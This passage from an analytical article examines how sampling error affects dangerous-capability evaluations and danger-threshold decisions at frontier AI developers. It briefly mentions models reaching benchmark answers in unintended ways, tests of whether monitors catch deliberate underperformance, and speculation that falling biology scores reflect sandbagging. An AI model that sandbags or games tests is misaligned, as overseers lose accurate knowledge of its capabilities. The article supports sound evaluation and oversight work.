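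The same thing happens in reverse near the top of the scale. A model with a true rate of 99% gets a perfect score on 40 items 67% of the time, and a better model can't score higher. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. These tasks can't reveal a large difference between the two models. Epoch AI makes a similar point about early comparisons of the pair, which relied on several nearly saturated benchmarks. Newer and harder suites later showed a clearer gap in favour of Mythos Preview.

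Long tasks produce sudden rises for a different reason, which more items would not cure. If a model must complete 32 steps in a row and completes each one with probability r, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is r³². Small gains in r then have a large effect:

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Chance of at least one finish in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
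| 85% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | more than 99% |

If every step on The Last Ones were equally hard, a model that improved from 90% to 95% reliability per step would halve its errors but become more than five times as likely to finish. Finishing 30% of the time would take 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing 60% of the time would take 98.4%. So even if the newer Mythos checkpoint really was twice as likely to finish, its underlying skill could have improved by only about two percentage points per step.

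The steps in a real attack chain vary in difficulty. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. In the simple model, where every step is equally reliable, that average implies a reliability of about 95% per step and a 22% chance of finishing. The probability of ten attempts without a finish would then be about 9%. A few difficult steps that stop most attempts would explain the result better. AISI reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which suggests that such steps exist. If one hard step blocks most attempts, a sudden rise in the finishing rate may mean that the new model has learned to do something the old one couldn't.

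### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had argued about apparent jumps for several years before these cyber tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The researchers collected many tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then scored much better. If dangerous skills appeared this way, tests of today's models would give little warning about the next generation.

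Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps in capability came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L tokens right with probability of about p^L, the same formula as for a chain of attack steps. Steady growth in p can then look like a sudden jump in the share of fully correct answers. In BIG-Bench, a widely used collection of tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest.

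They tested the explanation on arithmetic problems with models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they scored answers by how many tokens were wrong, the apparent jump became a gradual improvement. They then went back to exact scoring but generated many more test problems. The smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic at all, had low but measurable accuracy that was above chance and grew with model size. The extra problems made the test precise enough to detect this small ability, with the same models and scoring rule.

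Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), that exact scoring is often the right choice. Someone who asks for a sum wants the correct number, and there is no obvious way to give partial credit for a wrong one. This is a good objection to calling every such jump a mirage, since a steep rise in correct answers matters to users whatever its cause. It doesn't affect the point about sample size, because a test with too few problems can miss a small ability under any scoring rule.

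Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also addressed sample size in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They sampled answers until the model got the problem right, rather than stopping after a fixed number of attempts, which let them estimate very low success rates. Among small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test, success rates rose steadily with size, and these small improvements helped to predict how well larger models would do. But on some tasks, success grew faster than the usual scaling formula allowed. They found that multiplying the success rates of separate reasoning steps did not explain this growth, so the chain calculation can't account for every steep rise, even when the measurement is precise.

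*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence for real jumps. It compares models by their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The same pattern appeared on continuous measures, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer, so coarse right-or-wrong scoring can't explain the threshold.

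A later study suggests that both sides may be partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small models many times with different random starting points. On some tasks, each model either learned the skill well or hardly learned it at all, and larger models were more likely to learn it. The average over many training runs therefore changed smoothly with model size, but a developer who trains a large model only once or a few times could see a sudden jump from one model to the next. That jump would be real for that model, and testing the model on more items would confirm it.

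A dangerous-capability suite with tens of items is usually too small to distinguish steady growth from a low rate and the sudden arrival of a new skill. A score of zero for one model and 20% for the next is consistent with both. On a multi-step range, counting completed steps helps because it measures partial progress, which can matter even when only a complete attack would do serious harm. In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Counting only finished attacks would have shown ten failures for Opus 4.6, but not that it was already getting halfway through the network.

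## Can noise move a model across a danger threshold?

When developers compare two models, they can report the difference with an error bar without deciding which is more capable. With a danger threshold, they must decide whether to add safeguards. If a model's true rate is close to the cut-off, sampling error can put its score on either side.

### A model just below the cut-off

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 independent items, with one run each, and treats 20 or more successes as an alarm. The model's true rate is 45%, so it shouldn't raise one. It will solve 18 items on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1, and the chance that it solves at least 20 is

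Σ C(40, s) × 0.45^s × 0.55^(40 − s) = 0.316, summed over s = 20 to 40.

The model therefore triggers the alarm about 32% of the time. If the developer tested it again on 40 fresh items, only one of the two tests would trigger the alarm in 2 × 0.316 × 0.684 = 43% of cases, which is only slightly less often than two coin tosses differ (50%).

The two tests agree more often when they use the same 40 items. The size of the effect depends on the correlation between runs of the same item, which Mustahsan and colleagues found to be between about 0.3 and 0.8 on a test of reasoning and tool use. The two tests disagree about 34% of the time if the correlation is 1/3, as when difficulty is evenly spread, and about 19% of the time if it is 0.77.

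Repeated tests can agree with each other and still be wrong. With a correlation of 1/3, about 14% of possible 40-item suites would be so easy for this model that its average over unlimited runs would reach 50%. A developer using one of those suites could repeat the test many times and keep getting the same false alarm.

### Three rules for the same score

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a paper from AISI, describe the difficulty with a limit of 25%. Few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous, yet a bare score gives no other way to decide. They argue that developers need decision criteria based on probabilities. For the 40-item suite, with a limit of 50% and exact one-sided 95% bounds, there are three obvious candidates:

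- The *score rule*: act if the score reaches the limit (20 successes or more).
- The *precautionary rule*: act unless the upper bound lies below the limit (15 or more).
- The *proof rule*: act only if the lower bound lies above the limit (26 or more).

The cut-offs of 15 and 26 are calculated for a model whose true rate is exactly 50%. Such a model solves 14 items or fewer 4.0% of the time and 15 or fewer 7.7% of the time, so 14 is the highest score that rules out a rate of 50%. By symmetry, 26 is the lowest score that shows a rate above 50%. Scores from 15 to 25, a quarter of the scale, don't show whether the true rate is above or below 50%. With 160 items, the inconclusive range would cover about an eighth of the scale.

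The table gives the chance that the developer acts under each rule.

| True rate | Score rule | Precautionary rule | Proof rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1% | 19% | less than 1% |
| 40% | 13% | 68% | less than 1% |
| 45% | 32% | 87% | 1% |
| 50% | 56% | 96% | 4% |
| 55% | 79% | 99% | 13% |
| 60% | 93% | more than 99% | 32% |
| 70% | more than 99% | more than 99% | 81% |

A *false alarm* means acting on a model below the limit, and a *miss* means failing to act on one above it. The precautionary rule almost never misses, but it flags a model with a true rate of 40% about two times in three. The proof rule almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses a model with a true rate of 60% about two times in three.

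The choice between them depends on what each error costs. Let P be the probability, given the score, that the true rate is above the limit, and suppose a miss costs M times as much as a false alarm. Acting has the lower expected cost when P × M is greater than 1 − P, or

P > 1/(1 + M).

If every true rate seemed equally likely before the test, P is 3.0% after 14 successes and 5.9% after 15. Starting to act at 15 is therefore best if a miss is between about 16 and 33 times as bad as a false alarm. The proof rule is best if a false alarm is 16 to 33 times as bad as a miss, and the score rule is best if the two are equally bad. This calculation treats all misses as equally bad, although missing a model at 51% would presumably matter less than missing one at 80%. Even so, the proof rule seems hard to defend for a capability that might help someone kill thousands of people.

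The rules also put the burden of proof on different people. Under the precautionary rule, a developer who wants to avoid safeguards has to show that the model is below the limit. With four items, even a score of zero wouldn't be enough, because a model with a true rate of 50% fails all four 6% of the time. Under the proof rule, whoever wants safeguards has to show that the model is above the limit, and a perfect score on four items wouldn't be enough. Developers therefore have a reason to build larger tests under the precautionary rule and a reason to avoid them under the proof rule. The effect is stronger at lower limits. If the limit is 10%, the precautionary rule requires safeguards even after a score of zero unless the suite has at least 29 items.

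The threshold may itself be an estimate. OpenAI's threshold for TroubleshootingBench, for example, is an 80th percentile estimated from the scores of 12 scientists. If they were a random sample of qualified scientists, there would be a 7% chance (0.8^12) that all 12 scored below the true 80th percentile.

### More tests and more checkpoints

A developer that runs several suites has to decide how to combine their alarms. If one alarm is enough, a model with a true rate of 45% on each of three independent suites will trigger at least one alarm 68% of the time. If every suite has to trigger an alarm, misses become more common. A model with a true rate of 55% on each of four suites will trigger all four alarms only 38% of the time.

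Both kinds of rule appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. One biology test has ten items, and a model reaches the threshold if it fully succeeds on any one of them. A model with a 5% chance on each item would reach the threshold 40% of the time. Another test has four parts, and a model has to match human performance on all of them. Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on three, so it did not reach that threshold.

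Anthropic also tests several snapshots of a model from different points in training and uses the highest score. Suppose five snapshots all have a true rate of 45% and take the same 40-item test. If difficulty is evenly spread, at least one of them will cross the danger threshold about 72% of the time, compared with 32% for a single snapshot. This method errs on the side of caution, but the highest score will tend to overstate what the released model can do.

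If a developer retests only after an alarm, and acts only when the second test, on fresh items, confirms the first, the false-alarm rate for a model at 45% falls from 32% to 10%. But the chance of missing a model at 55% rises from 21% to 38%. Pooling the two tests into a single 80-item test would use the same data without biasing the result towards a pass.

### Close calls at Anthropic

In November 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.5 needed stronger protection than AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third of its levels of safeguards. Two capability thresholds mattered. A model would cross the AI research threshold if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It would cross the weapons threshold if it could raise a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. Anthropic had set numerical cut-offs for many of its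 tests in advance, and three results came very close to them:

| Test | Cut-off | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 hard software problems | above 50%, averaged over ten trials | 21 of 45 (46.7%) |
| AI research tasks, second suite | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Virology planning trial with human experts | more than 2 times the control group's score | 1.97 times |

The software problems test for a lower milestone, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. If the score of 21 is the rounded average of ten trials and difficulty is evenly spread, the 95% interval for the model's success rate on similar problems is about 37% to 56%. The model would probably fall short again in another ten trials on the same problems, but it would have roughly a 30% chance of passing in ten trials on 45 new problems.

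On the research suite, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the AI research threshold, while a higher score required closer scrutiny. The model scored 0.604. If the items were independent and scored as pass or fail, it would take about 40,000 of them to show with 95% confidence that a score of 0.604 reflected a true rate above 0.6. Partial credit, which this suite allows, would reduce that number, but it would still be impractically large.

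In the virology trial, experts who could use the model averaged 0.668, and the ratio of 1.97 implies that the control group, which had only the internet, averaged about 0.339. If the control group had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have been 2. For illustration, if each group had ten people and a standard deviation of 0.15 in their scores, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.7. Anthropic describes the cut-off as highly conservative, because a single critical error would probably make a protocol unworkable and the assisted experts still averaged 5.8 critical errors.

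Anthropic concluded that the model crossed neither capability threshold and released it under ASL-3. The scores could not support that verdict for AI research, because the model had passed most of the cut-offs in one research suite and narrowly passed the other. The company relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding tool. None of the 18 thought that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. If they were a random sample of such users, we could be 95% confident that at most 15% of the whole group would think so. Sampling error in the survey is therefore a minor worry compared with whether employees can judge this reliably, particularly when their employer wants to release the model.

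The verdict on biological weapons relied on both scores and judgement. The model stayed below both cut-offs in the virology trial and below the cut-offs on three of six computational tasks. An outside expert who questioned it for two days found some of its ideas credible, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign. The company admits that it ruled out the threshold less clearly than it would like. It blames much of the uncertainty on its limited understanding of how state weapons programmes work, which more test items would not fix.

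Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, a blog commentary on the release, calls the choice of ASL-3 a non-trivial decision. Anthropic also changed its approach to AI research by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It said this would spare it difficult decisions about borderline cases.

### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

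Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets danger thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, and the company uses lower alert thresholds to flag models that may be approaching them. In the framework's first version, from May 2024, the company planned early-warning tests with a buffer large enough to cover the time until the next round. It aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning.

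Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released in April 2026, added another early level. According to a newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new Tracked Capability Levels apply when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. Reaching one leads to an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. The summary doesn't give the scores, so it doesn't show how close the model came to the critical level or how much the verdict depended on judgement. A noisy result matters less at an alert threshold than at a critical level, because reaching the alert threshold mainly leads to closer scrutiny of the model.

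### Why OpenAI could not rule out Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. This followed the logic of the precautionary rule, although OpenAI didn't mention a confidence bound. It had reached its conclusion the night before, based on preliminary evidence from tests over the previous few days. It continued testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

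On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical threshold. Benchmark scores supported this decision but probably couldn't have settled it. Leakage may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and the replacement test had only 20 items. Astra did much better on those items than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a large improvement doesn't show that a model has reached a particular level. The cyber section of OpenAI's system card doesn't specify what score would count as Critical.

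The strongest evidence came from the expert-supervised trials, in which Astra broke into both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These successes were verified, so they need no error bar. However, OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, or new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets. Two targets are a small sample, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. No score could settle whether two successes showed a general ability, so OpenAI's experts had to judge. Their judgement was reasonable, given that Astra worked without human guidance and found previously unknown flaws in both targets.

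Scores played a larger part when OpenAI judged a model to be below the threshold. On three of the biology prediction tests, the company scored both the release version of Astra and a version trained not to refuse requests. Both versions missed the threshold on all three tests, so the choice of version did not affect these results. The versions differed by 0.05 on one test, where the better one fell 0.20 short, and by 0.03 on another, where the better one fell 0.30 short. On the third, where lower scores are better, they differed by 0.55 and the better one missed by 3.2.

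The result for AI self-improvement may be less secure. Astra fixed 32 of 41 bugs (78%) in a test built from OpenAI's own research experiments. OpenAI says this score is below its indicative threshold for High, but the 95% Wilson interval is 63% to 88%. If the threshold is 80% or 85%, the test can't show that the model is below it.

### Has a retest reversed a verdict?

None of these cases includes a reversal, so none shows that noise moved a model across a danger threshold. Astra's status changed between August and September, but OpenAI went from suspecting that the model was Critical to concluding that it was, after gathering more and better evidence. Chance could easily have put Opus 4.5's score of 0.604 below 0.6, but that would have given Anthropic one more test result in favour of the verdict it reached anyway.

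This is weak evidence that noise doesn't matter, because a reversal would be hard to spot. Developers usually publish one verdict for each model, based on many tests, and seldom repeat a whole assessment on fresh items. If they test a new checkpoint instead, a different result may reflect a real change in ability. Scoring corrections can also look like noise. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check found three more answers the model had reached in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a web-research test. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. BrowseComp has nothing to do with danger thresholds, but the correction was more than half the size of the margin on Anthropic's research suite.

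### The case for a buffer

A safety buffer is a gap between the score that raises an alarm and the level that would be dangerous. One reason for it is sampling error. In the 40-item example, the alarm has to be set at 15 successes, or 37.5%, to catch a model at the 50% limit at least 95% of the time. A second reason is that models improve between tests. If the true success rate could rise by ten percentage points before the next round, the alarm would have to be set at 11 successes to catch models at 40% as reliably. A third reason, from the Frontier Model Forum, is that users often find better prompts and tools after a release, so a test result may be valid only for a limited time.

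A theoretical model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, shows why waiting for a test to confirm a dangerous ability leads to late warnings. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect and take the highest level that a model passes as the estimate. The estimate can't exceed the model's true level, y, because tests above that level always fail. If the tests have the same sensitivity, r, at every level above a threshold y*, the chance of detecting that the model has crossed it is

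1 − e^(−r(y − y*)).

The chance of detection is zero when the AI model reaches the threshold y* and grows as it moves past. It reaches 95% when y is 3/r above y*, so doubling the sensitivity r halves the delay. Setting the alarm below the threshold can make up for this delay, but the mathematical model leaves out false alarms, so it can't be used to work out how far below the alarm should be.

The main objection to buffers is that they cause false alarms. The alarm at 11 successes would go off about 69% of the time for a model with a true rate of 30%, and about 16% of the time even for one at 20%. If each alarm triggered full safeguards, the harm could be large. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A false alarm can therefore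 reduce safety as well as revenue, because defenders have to wait for a tool that could help them find flaws.

A buffer can also be too wide to be informative. Opus 4.5 passed the lower cut-offs on three of six computational biology tasks, but earlier models had already passed the same three. Once every new model passes the lower cut-offs, developers need another way to tell the models apart, and Anthropic often relied on expert judgement.

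These objections are much weaker if an alarm leads first to more testing. The Forum notes that developers may prefer to test too many models in depth, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running extra tests. In the 40-item example, a developer could treat 15 successes as an alarm, then test the model on 160 fresh items and add safeguards unless the second result ruled out a true rate of 50%. A model with a true rate of 40% would then trigger safeguards about 13% of the time instead of 68%. But the chance of missing a model at exactly 50% would rise from 4% to 9%, and someone would have to write 160 more items.

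Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for its long virology tasks. A score below 50% rules out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% confirms it, and anything in between leads to further evaluation. This middle zone is a sensible way to handle noise, provided the developer keeps temporary safeguards in place until the extra tests are done. Otherwise, it could release a model while the results were still inconclusive, which would amount to using the proof rule.

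## Do developers report this uncertainty, and what do standards ask?

In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the number of items in nearly every dangerous-capability suite and the number of runs in two of them. The text has no confidence intervals for these results, although other parts of the card do. Under published guidance, developers should report uncertainty, but most of that guidance is voluntary.

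### Two levels of detail in one card

The dangerous-capability section of Astra's card covers biology, hacking and AI research. OpenAI gives the number of runs for only two of the suites, ExploitBench and SRE-Bench. The captions in this section don't define any error bars, and OpenAI doesn't report whether chance could explain any of the differences between Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI does report uncertainty elsewhere in the card. It gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In a test of harmful requests that include images, it says a drop in one score is not statistically significant. It also names its interval method, Wilson, in a test of whether monitors can catch a model that deliberately underperforms. That test uses 400 questions from WMDP, the question bank on hazardous knowledge, so OpenAI gives intervals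 for monitoring results on hazard questions but not for its main hazard scores.

The table records what the text and captions state. The last row comes from the GPT-5.5 card, and all the others come from Astra's card.

| Results | Date | Dangerous-capability test? | Items | Runs per item | Interval | Comparison test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's automated suites | Sept 2026 | yes | nearly all | two suites | none | none |
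| Irregular's hacking suites | Sept 2026 | yes | all three | none | none | none |
| SecureBio's biology tests | Sept 2026 | yes | one test | none | none | none |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks | Sept 2026 | no | none | none | 95%, method not named | none |
| OpenAI, image requests | Sept 2026 | no | none | none | none | "not statistically significant", test not named |
| OpenAI, deliberate underperformance | Sept 2026 | no | 400 and 50 | 3 | 95%, Wilson | none |
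| AISI, maths without written reasoning | Sept 2026 | no | none | none | 95%, bootstrap | none |
| AISI's expert hacking tasks | 2026 | yes | 21, inferred | 5 | ±, type not named | none |

OpenAI names its method for calculating intervals, but it sampled each task three times and doesn't specify whether it counted tasks or samples. For a rate of 50% on 50 tasks, the Wilson interval is 37% to 63%. Wrongly counting all 150 samples as independent results would narrow it to 42% to 58%.

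In the executive summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic similarly describes a small drop on an election test as "within the margin of error", but gives no margin of error when it says the model "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks. A summary can't include every interval, but the second comparison matters more because Anthropic used it to decide that Opus 5.5 lacked the higher of two levels of weapons capability.

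OpenAI has since made it clearer which scores its verdicts depend on. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, lists the tests used to assess each danger threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". The card covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on Zvi's blog, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement and Sol had not.

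The commentary also notes that results on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and raises the possibility that models are deliberately underperforming. The fall could also be due to chance, and a paired comparison would show how plausible that is.

### What readers can and can't work out for themselves

When a developer reports the number of successes and the number of items, readers can calculate a rough interval. On Sandbox Bench, Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges and Sol solved one. Assuming one run of each challenge, the 95% Wilson intervals are 27% to 65% for Astra and 1% to 22% for Sol. Readers can also test the difference with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the challenges that one model solved and the other didn't. If Astra solved the challenge that Sol did, there are nine of these, all solved by Astra, and the p-value is 0.4%. If it didn't, there are eleven, ten of them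 solved by Astra, and the p-value is 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant in both cases, and OpenAI could have reported this in a sentence.

A result can be hard to interpret when a report omits the number of runs. On the 108 open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% if refusals count as successes. Both scores are below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 54%. The lower score works out to 44.67 correct answers out of 108, so it can't come from one pass-or-fail run per question. It matches 134 successes in 324 attempts, or three runs per question, although other numbers of runs would also fit.

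The higher score equals 49 of 108. With one run per question, its Wilson interval would be 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold. With three runs and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same question, the interval would be about 38% to 53%, which excludes it. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology anyway because it passed the threshold on the other three suites. In a closer case, the unreported number of runs could determine whether the score supported the verdict.

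SecureBio's results are harder to interpret because most of them lack item counts. Astra scored 61.6% on a test called WCB, and Sol scored 67.6%. If the test had 100 questions, an unpaired comparison would put the gap at 6 ± 13 points, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, it would be 6 ± 4 points, which would be good evidence that Astra did worse.

SecureBio leaves out the questions a model refuses, so two models' scores on the same test can be based on different numbers of questions. OpenAI reports both a raw score and one that counts refusals as successes. On its 60 tacit-knowledge questions, Astra scored 63.33% and 90.00% by these two measures. If Astra had one run per question, it got 38 right, refused 16 and got six wrong. SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Readers therefore need the number of refusals as well as the number of items.

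Even a full set of counts isn't enough to estimate the sampling error of a score that isn't pass or fail. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model predicts how 411 mutations change a protein's function, given data for about half of them. The score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, averaged over three sets of measurements. Astra scored 0.40, a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35, and Sol scored 0.30. Readers can't tell whether differences of 0.05 or 0.10 are larger than noise without the individual predictions, which only OpenAI has.

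Readers often can't use the scores in old cards for this comparison either. OpenAI changed the scoring of ExploitBench after Sol's card, which slightly raised scores, and improved the grading of SEC-bench Pro. A fair comparison needs both models' results under the same scoring rules. OpenAI has these results and can compare them item by item.

### Error bars that cover only 68%

An error bar in a chart is easy to misread if the caption doesn't define it. Many bars extend one standard error either side of the score, and such a bar contains the true rate about 68% of the time. A 95% bar is almost twice as long. For a model that solves 20 of 40 items, a one-standard-error bar runs from 42% to 58%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 35% to 65%.

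The same chart can be weak or strong evidence of a difference between two models, depending on what its error bars represent. If the bars are equally long, just fail to overlap, and show one standard error either side of each score, the scores are two standard errors apart. In an unpaired comparison, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each score, so the gap is only 1.41 times the standard error of the difference. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large 16% of the time. If the bars show 95% intervals instead, equally good models would produce such a gap only about 0.6% of the time.

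Arawjo argues against error bars that show one standard error in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), a post on his Stats for Evals newsletter. He says viewers treat the bars as almost certain to contain the true value, and he recommends labelled 95% intervals instead. He suggests roughly doubling the bars to convert an existing chart. Doubling works for large tests but not for many dangerous-capability suites. Sol's one success in 22 on Sandbox Bench would have a one-standard-error bar from 0% to 9%. Doubling it gives −4% to 13%, whereas the Wilson interval is 1% to 22%. Arawjo also warns that the standard error is a poor guide below about 30 items.

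His post also surveys how organisations present uncertainty:

- Anthropic labelled some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether the bars were standard errors or confidence intervals.
- Google DeepMind gave accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system.
- Scale AI, a data and testing company, gave a plus-or-minus figure with no definition, and its full leaderboard called it only a "range".
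- Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors, but in only two views of an interactive chart.
- METR used 95% intervals for its estimates of task length and labelled them, but drew them so faintly that they were hard to see.

Arawjo came across these examples mostly in general tests, so they can't show how often developers use each kind of bar in dangerous-capability reports. He also overstates the contrast between METR and leading AI companies when he praises METR for doing what they don't seem able to do. OpenAI reported 95% intervals in its o3-mini card in 2025 and does so in parts of Astra's card. But his complaint about labels is sound, and Anthropic's label shows why the method matters as well as the confidence level. Its reference to sampling "within problems" suggests that the bars cover only variation between attempts at the same item, not variation from the choice of items.

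Viewers tend to treat the ends of error bars as sharp boundaries, even when the bars are correctly labelled. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which people drew more accurate conclusions from charts that faded out gradually. He proposes a bar that is solid across the 95% interval and almost transparent by the end of the 99.9% interval. That would help in a chart of many models, but for a single score near a danger threshold, the numbers are more useful because readers can compare them directly with the threshold.

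### What the guidance asks for

Miller's advice is the most detailed guidance on the statistics. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarises it as five recommendations:

1. Report the standard error of each score, calculated with the central limit theorem.
2. Use clustered standard errors when items are related.
3. Reduce run-to-run variation by repeating items, or by using the model's answer probabilities where possible.
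4. Compare models item by item, and report the difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between their scores.
5. Work out in advance how many items and runs the test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

The first recommendation is compatible with Arawjo's, since a developer can give the standard error in a table and use 95% intervals in its charts. For a small suite, though, the interval should come from a method such as Wilson's, for the reasons Bowyer and colleagues found.

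The correlation in the fourth recommendation is especially useful to outside readers. Anthropic reports that it is usually between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. If OpenAI had reported the correlation for AISI's expert tasks, readers could have checked whether GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 was statistically significant.

In its fifth recommendation, Anthropic suggests that researchers might decide a test with few questions isn't worth running on a particular pair of models. That makes sense if they only want to rank the two, but a dangerous-capability test of seven very hard attacks can still be worthwhile, because one verified success would show that the model can carry out such an attack.

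Anthropic gave broader advice in a research post, which Business Standard dates to 13 November 2026. Ryan lists the company's three priorities in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* as defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell improvements from noise. Anthropic also asks developers to document their test settings so others can reproduce the results. The post is mainly about how models behave, including whether they refuse too much or give harmful help late in a conversation. Its advice on uncertainty applies just as well to capability tests, where a small suite may inform a decision about release.

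In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty with their results. NIST's guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, so developers who follow it should state whether an interval covers only the items in the suite or also similar ones.

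### Which of these are binding

Miller's recommendations, Anthropic's post, STREAM and NIST's guidance are voluntary unless a developer has promised to follow them.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The article doesn't mention sample sizes, repeated runs or confidence intervals. A regulator could argue that a test without an estimate of its error falls short of the state of the art, but a developer could reply that the law doesn't require one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

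The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. This documentation has a different audience from a system card, so developers could give regulators a full statistical analysis and publish only the averages.

### Do secrecy and short schedules justify the gaps?

Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of a dangerous-capability test. OpenAI, for example, has not named the software in Sandbox Bench because its makers need time to fix the flaws. OpenAI also withholds the product names, configurations and methods used in its trials on a real browser and operating system. In biology, it shares its detailed threat scenarios only with selected outside experts, because publishing them could help an attacker.

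Developers can report item counts and intervals without revealing sensitive details about a test. OpenAI published the number of Sandbox Bench challenges in total and in each of three categories, along with each model's successes, without identifying any of the software. It also gave the number of its unpublished tacit-knowledge questions. Adding the interval of 27% to 65% to the score of 45.5% reveals no further operational detail.

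Lack of time is a better excuse for running fewer tests. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that AISI had limited time with the model and couldn't complete its planned monitoring tests on multi-step tasks. Developers also release models in quick succession. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card 75 days after Astra's, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days after the Opus 5.5 card, according to its *Announcements* page. A developer on that schedule may not have time to write new items or run every old one ten times.

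A Wilson interval takes almost no time to calculate, and a test with fewer runs has more uncertainty to report. Developers can also add statistics after a release. OpenAI updated Astra's card on several dates in September, correcting one set of health scores and adding results for other models, and it could have added intervals then too.

A more serious objection is that intervals can make results look more reliable than they are. OpenAI describes its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, tools or training might reveal more. Refusals moved Astra's tacit-knowledge score by 27 points, while the 95% interval for the raw score extends only about 12 points either side. Readers who saw only that interval might wrongly conclude that the model's ability was below the 80% threshold. OpenAI prevented this misreading by also reporting the adjusted score. Developers can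 do the same and label the interval as covering sampling error only.

Developers also have to explain why a score implies safety, which an interval can't do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain this, especially for biological threats, even when the results look strong. If a model outperforms experts on a troubleshooting test and its developer still calls it safe, a narrower interval won't settle whether the model is safe. The developer has to say which ability the model lacks and which test result shows that. An interval can then show whether the result is precise enough to support the explanation.

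## What helps when a test cannot be made much larger?

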